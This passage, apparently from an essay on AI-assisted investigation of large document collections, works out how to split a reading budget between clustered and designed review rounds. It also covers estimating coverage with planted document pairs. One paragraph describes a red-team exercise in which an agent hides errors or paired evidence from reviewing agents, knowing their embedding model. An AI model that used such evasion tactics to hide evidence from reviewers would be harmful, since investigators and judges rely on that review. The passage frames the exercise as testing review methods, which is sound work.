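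Relying on requests alone would mean trusting the debaters' choices, the same problem that Bowkis and colleagues see in letting an agent pick the key papers. When requests supplement other rounds, they can only add pairs. The judge should not treat an absence of requests as evidence that no conflict exists, because the probability that requests missed a conflict is unknown, unlike the probability that a random round missed one.

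### Dividing a reading budget

How many rounds to give each scheme depends on where the decisive pairs are likely to be. Suppose an investigator can run ten rounds and believes there is a 40% chance that clustering will bring the decisive pair together, a 20% chance that the pair is a memo and a spreadsheet that clustering separates, and a 40% chance that it is some other pair that clustering separates.

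The investigator should first choose whatever adds the most per round of reading. The semantic round adds 40 percentage points. Pairing memos with spreadsheets adds 20 points over 4.3 rounds, or nearly five per round. A designed round across clusters adds about one point. The table compares four plans, first if these beliefs are correct and then if clustering brings together only 10% of the decisive pairs and the rest follow no pattern of document type. The last column gives the chance for a pair in the least favourable position, such as one the company has deliberately made dissimilar.

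| Plan | Rounds of reading | Beliefs correct | Beliefs wrong | Least favourable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounds | 10 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Designed rounds without clustering | 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One semantic round, nine designed | 10 | 51% | 27% | 18% |
| One semantic round, memos with spreadsheets, four designed | 9.3 | 63% | 21% | 8% |

The semantic round improves the result in both cases and barely worsens it for the least favourable pair. Pairing by type is riskier because it leaves fewer rounds for everything else. It is worth the reading if there is more than about a 7% chance that the decisive pair is a memo and a spreadsheet in different clusters. The 0.7 of a round left over in the last plan would cover more than 800 requests from debaters.

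These figures assume that readers notice every decisive pair in their blocks. If they notice only 60%, the semantic round exposes 24% of all decisive pairs and leaves another 16% unnoticed. Giving the same blocks to fresh readers would then expose a further 9.6%, while a designed round would expose only about 0.7%. By this calculation, each semantic block should have four readers before any designed rounds begin. Four is too many if readers overlook a pair for the same reason each time, as copies of one model might well do. New SimHash rounds or slightly different clusters would at least show later readers each pair alongside different evidence.

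### Testing the plan with planted pairs

An investigator could test the belief that clustering brings together 40% of the decisive pairs by writing pairs of documents that settle a question only in combination, adding them to the corpus and counting how many pairs end up in the same block. If 20 of 50 planted pairs do, the estimate is 40%, with a range of about 28% to 54%. This part of the test needs only embeddings and a clustering program, so the investigator could use 1,000 pairs and narrow the range to about three points either way. Measuring how often readers notice the pairs requires reading the blocks, so that part would have to use fewer pairs.

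Planted pairs give a reliable estimate only if they resemble the real ones. Singhal and colleagues planted contradictory sentences among unrelated ones to test detection, and some of their pairs would be very easy to cluster. In one pair, both sentences describe tests for the same antibody in 122 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About a quarter of the patients changed between positive and negative results according to one sentence, while 95.6% stayed stable according to the other. Pairs like this would give far too high an estimate of how often clustering puts a related memo and spreadsheet together. The investigator should plant several kinds, including pairs that differ in format and chains with a single shared name, and estimate each kind separately.

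Someone who wants to hide evidence would choose even harder pairs. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise to learn which errors escape review and which review processes work. A red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to catch them with the help of other agents. In a version for jointly decisive evidence, the red team would hide pairs instead of single errors and would know which embedding model the blue team uses. The share of these pairs that clustering brings together would be a better guide to how it would perform on the brake company's files than the share for pairs that nobody had tried to separate. In a real investigation, someone would also have to remove the planted documents and any findings based on them before the judge saw the reports.

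Real conflicts can be used to check the result from the planted ones. Suppose readers find 12 contradictions in the semantic round and three in one random round, which again suggests about 150 in the whole corpus. Clustering has then brought together about 12 of the 150, or 8%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 3% to 40%, and it assumes that readers notice contradictions equally well in both kinds of block. It also requires an ordinary random round, because the later designed rounds contain no pairs from the same cluster. This is a reason to make the second round random even when the rest will follow a design.
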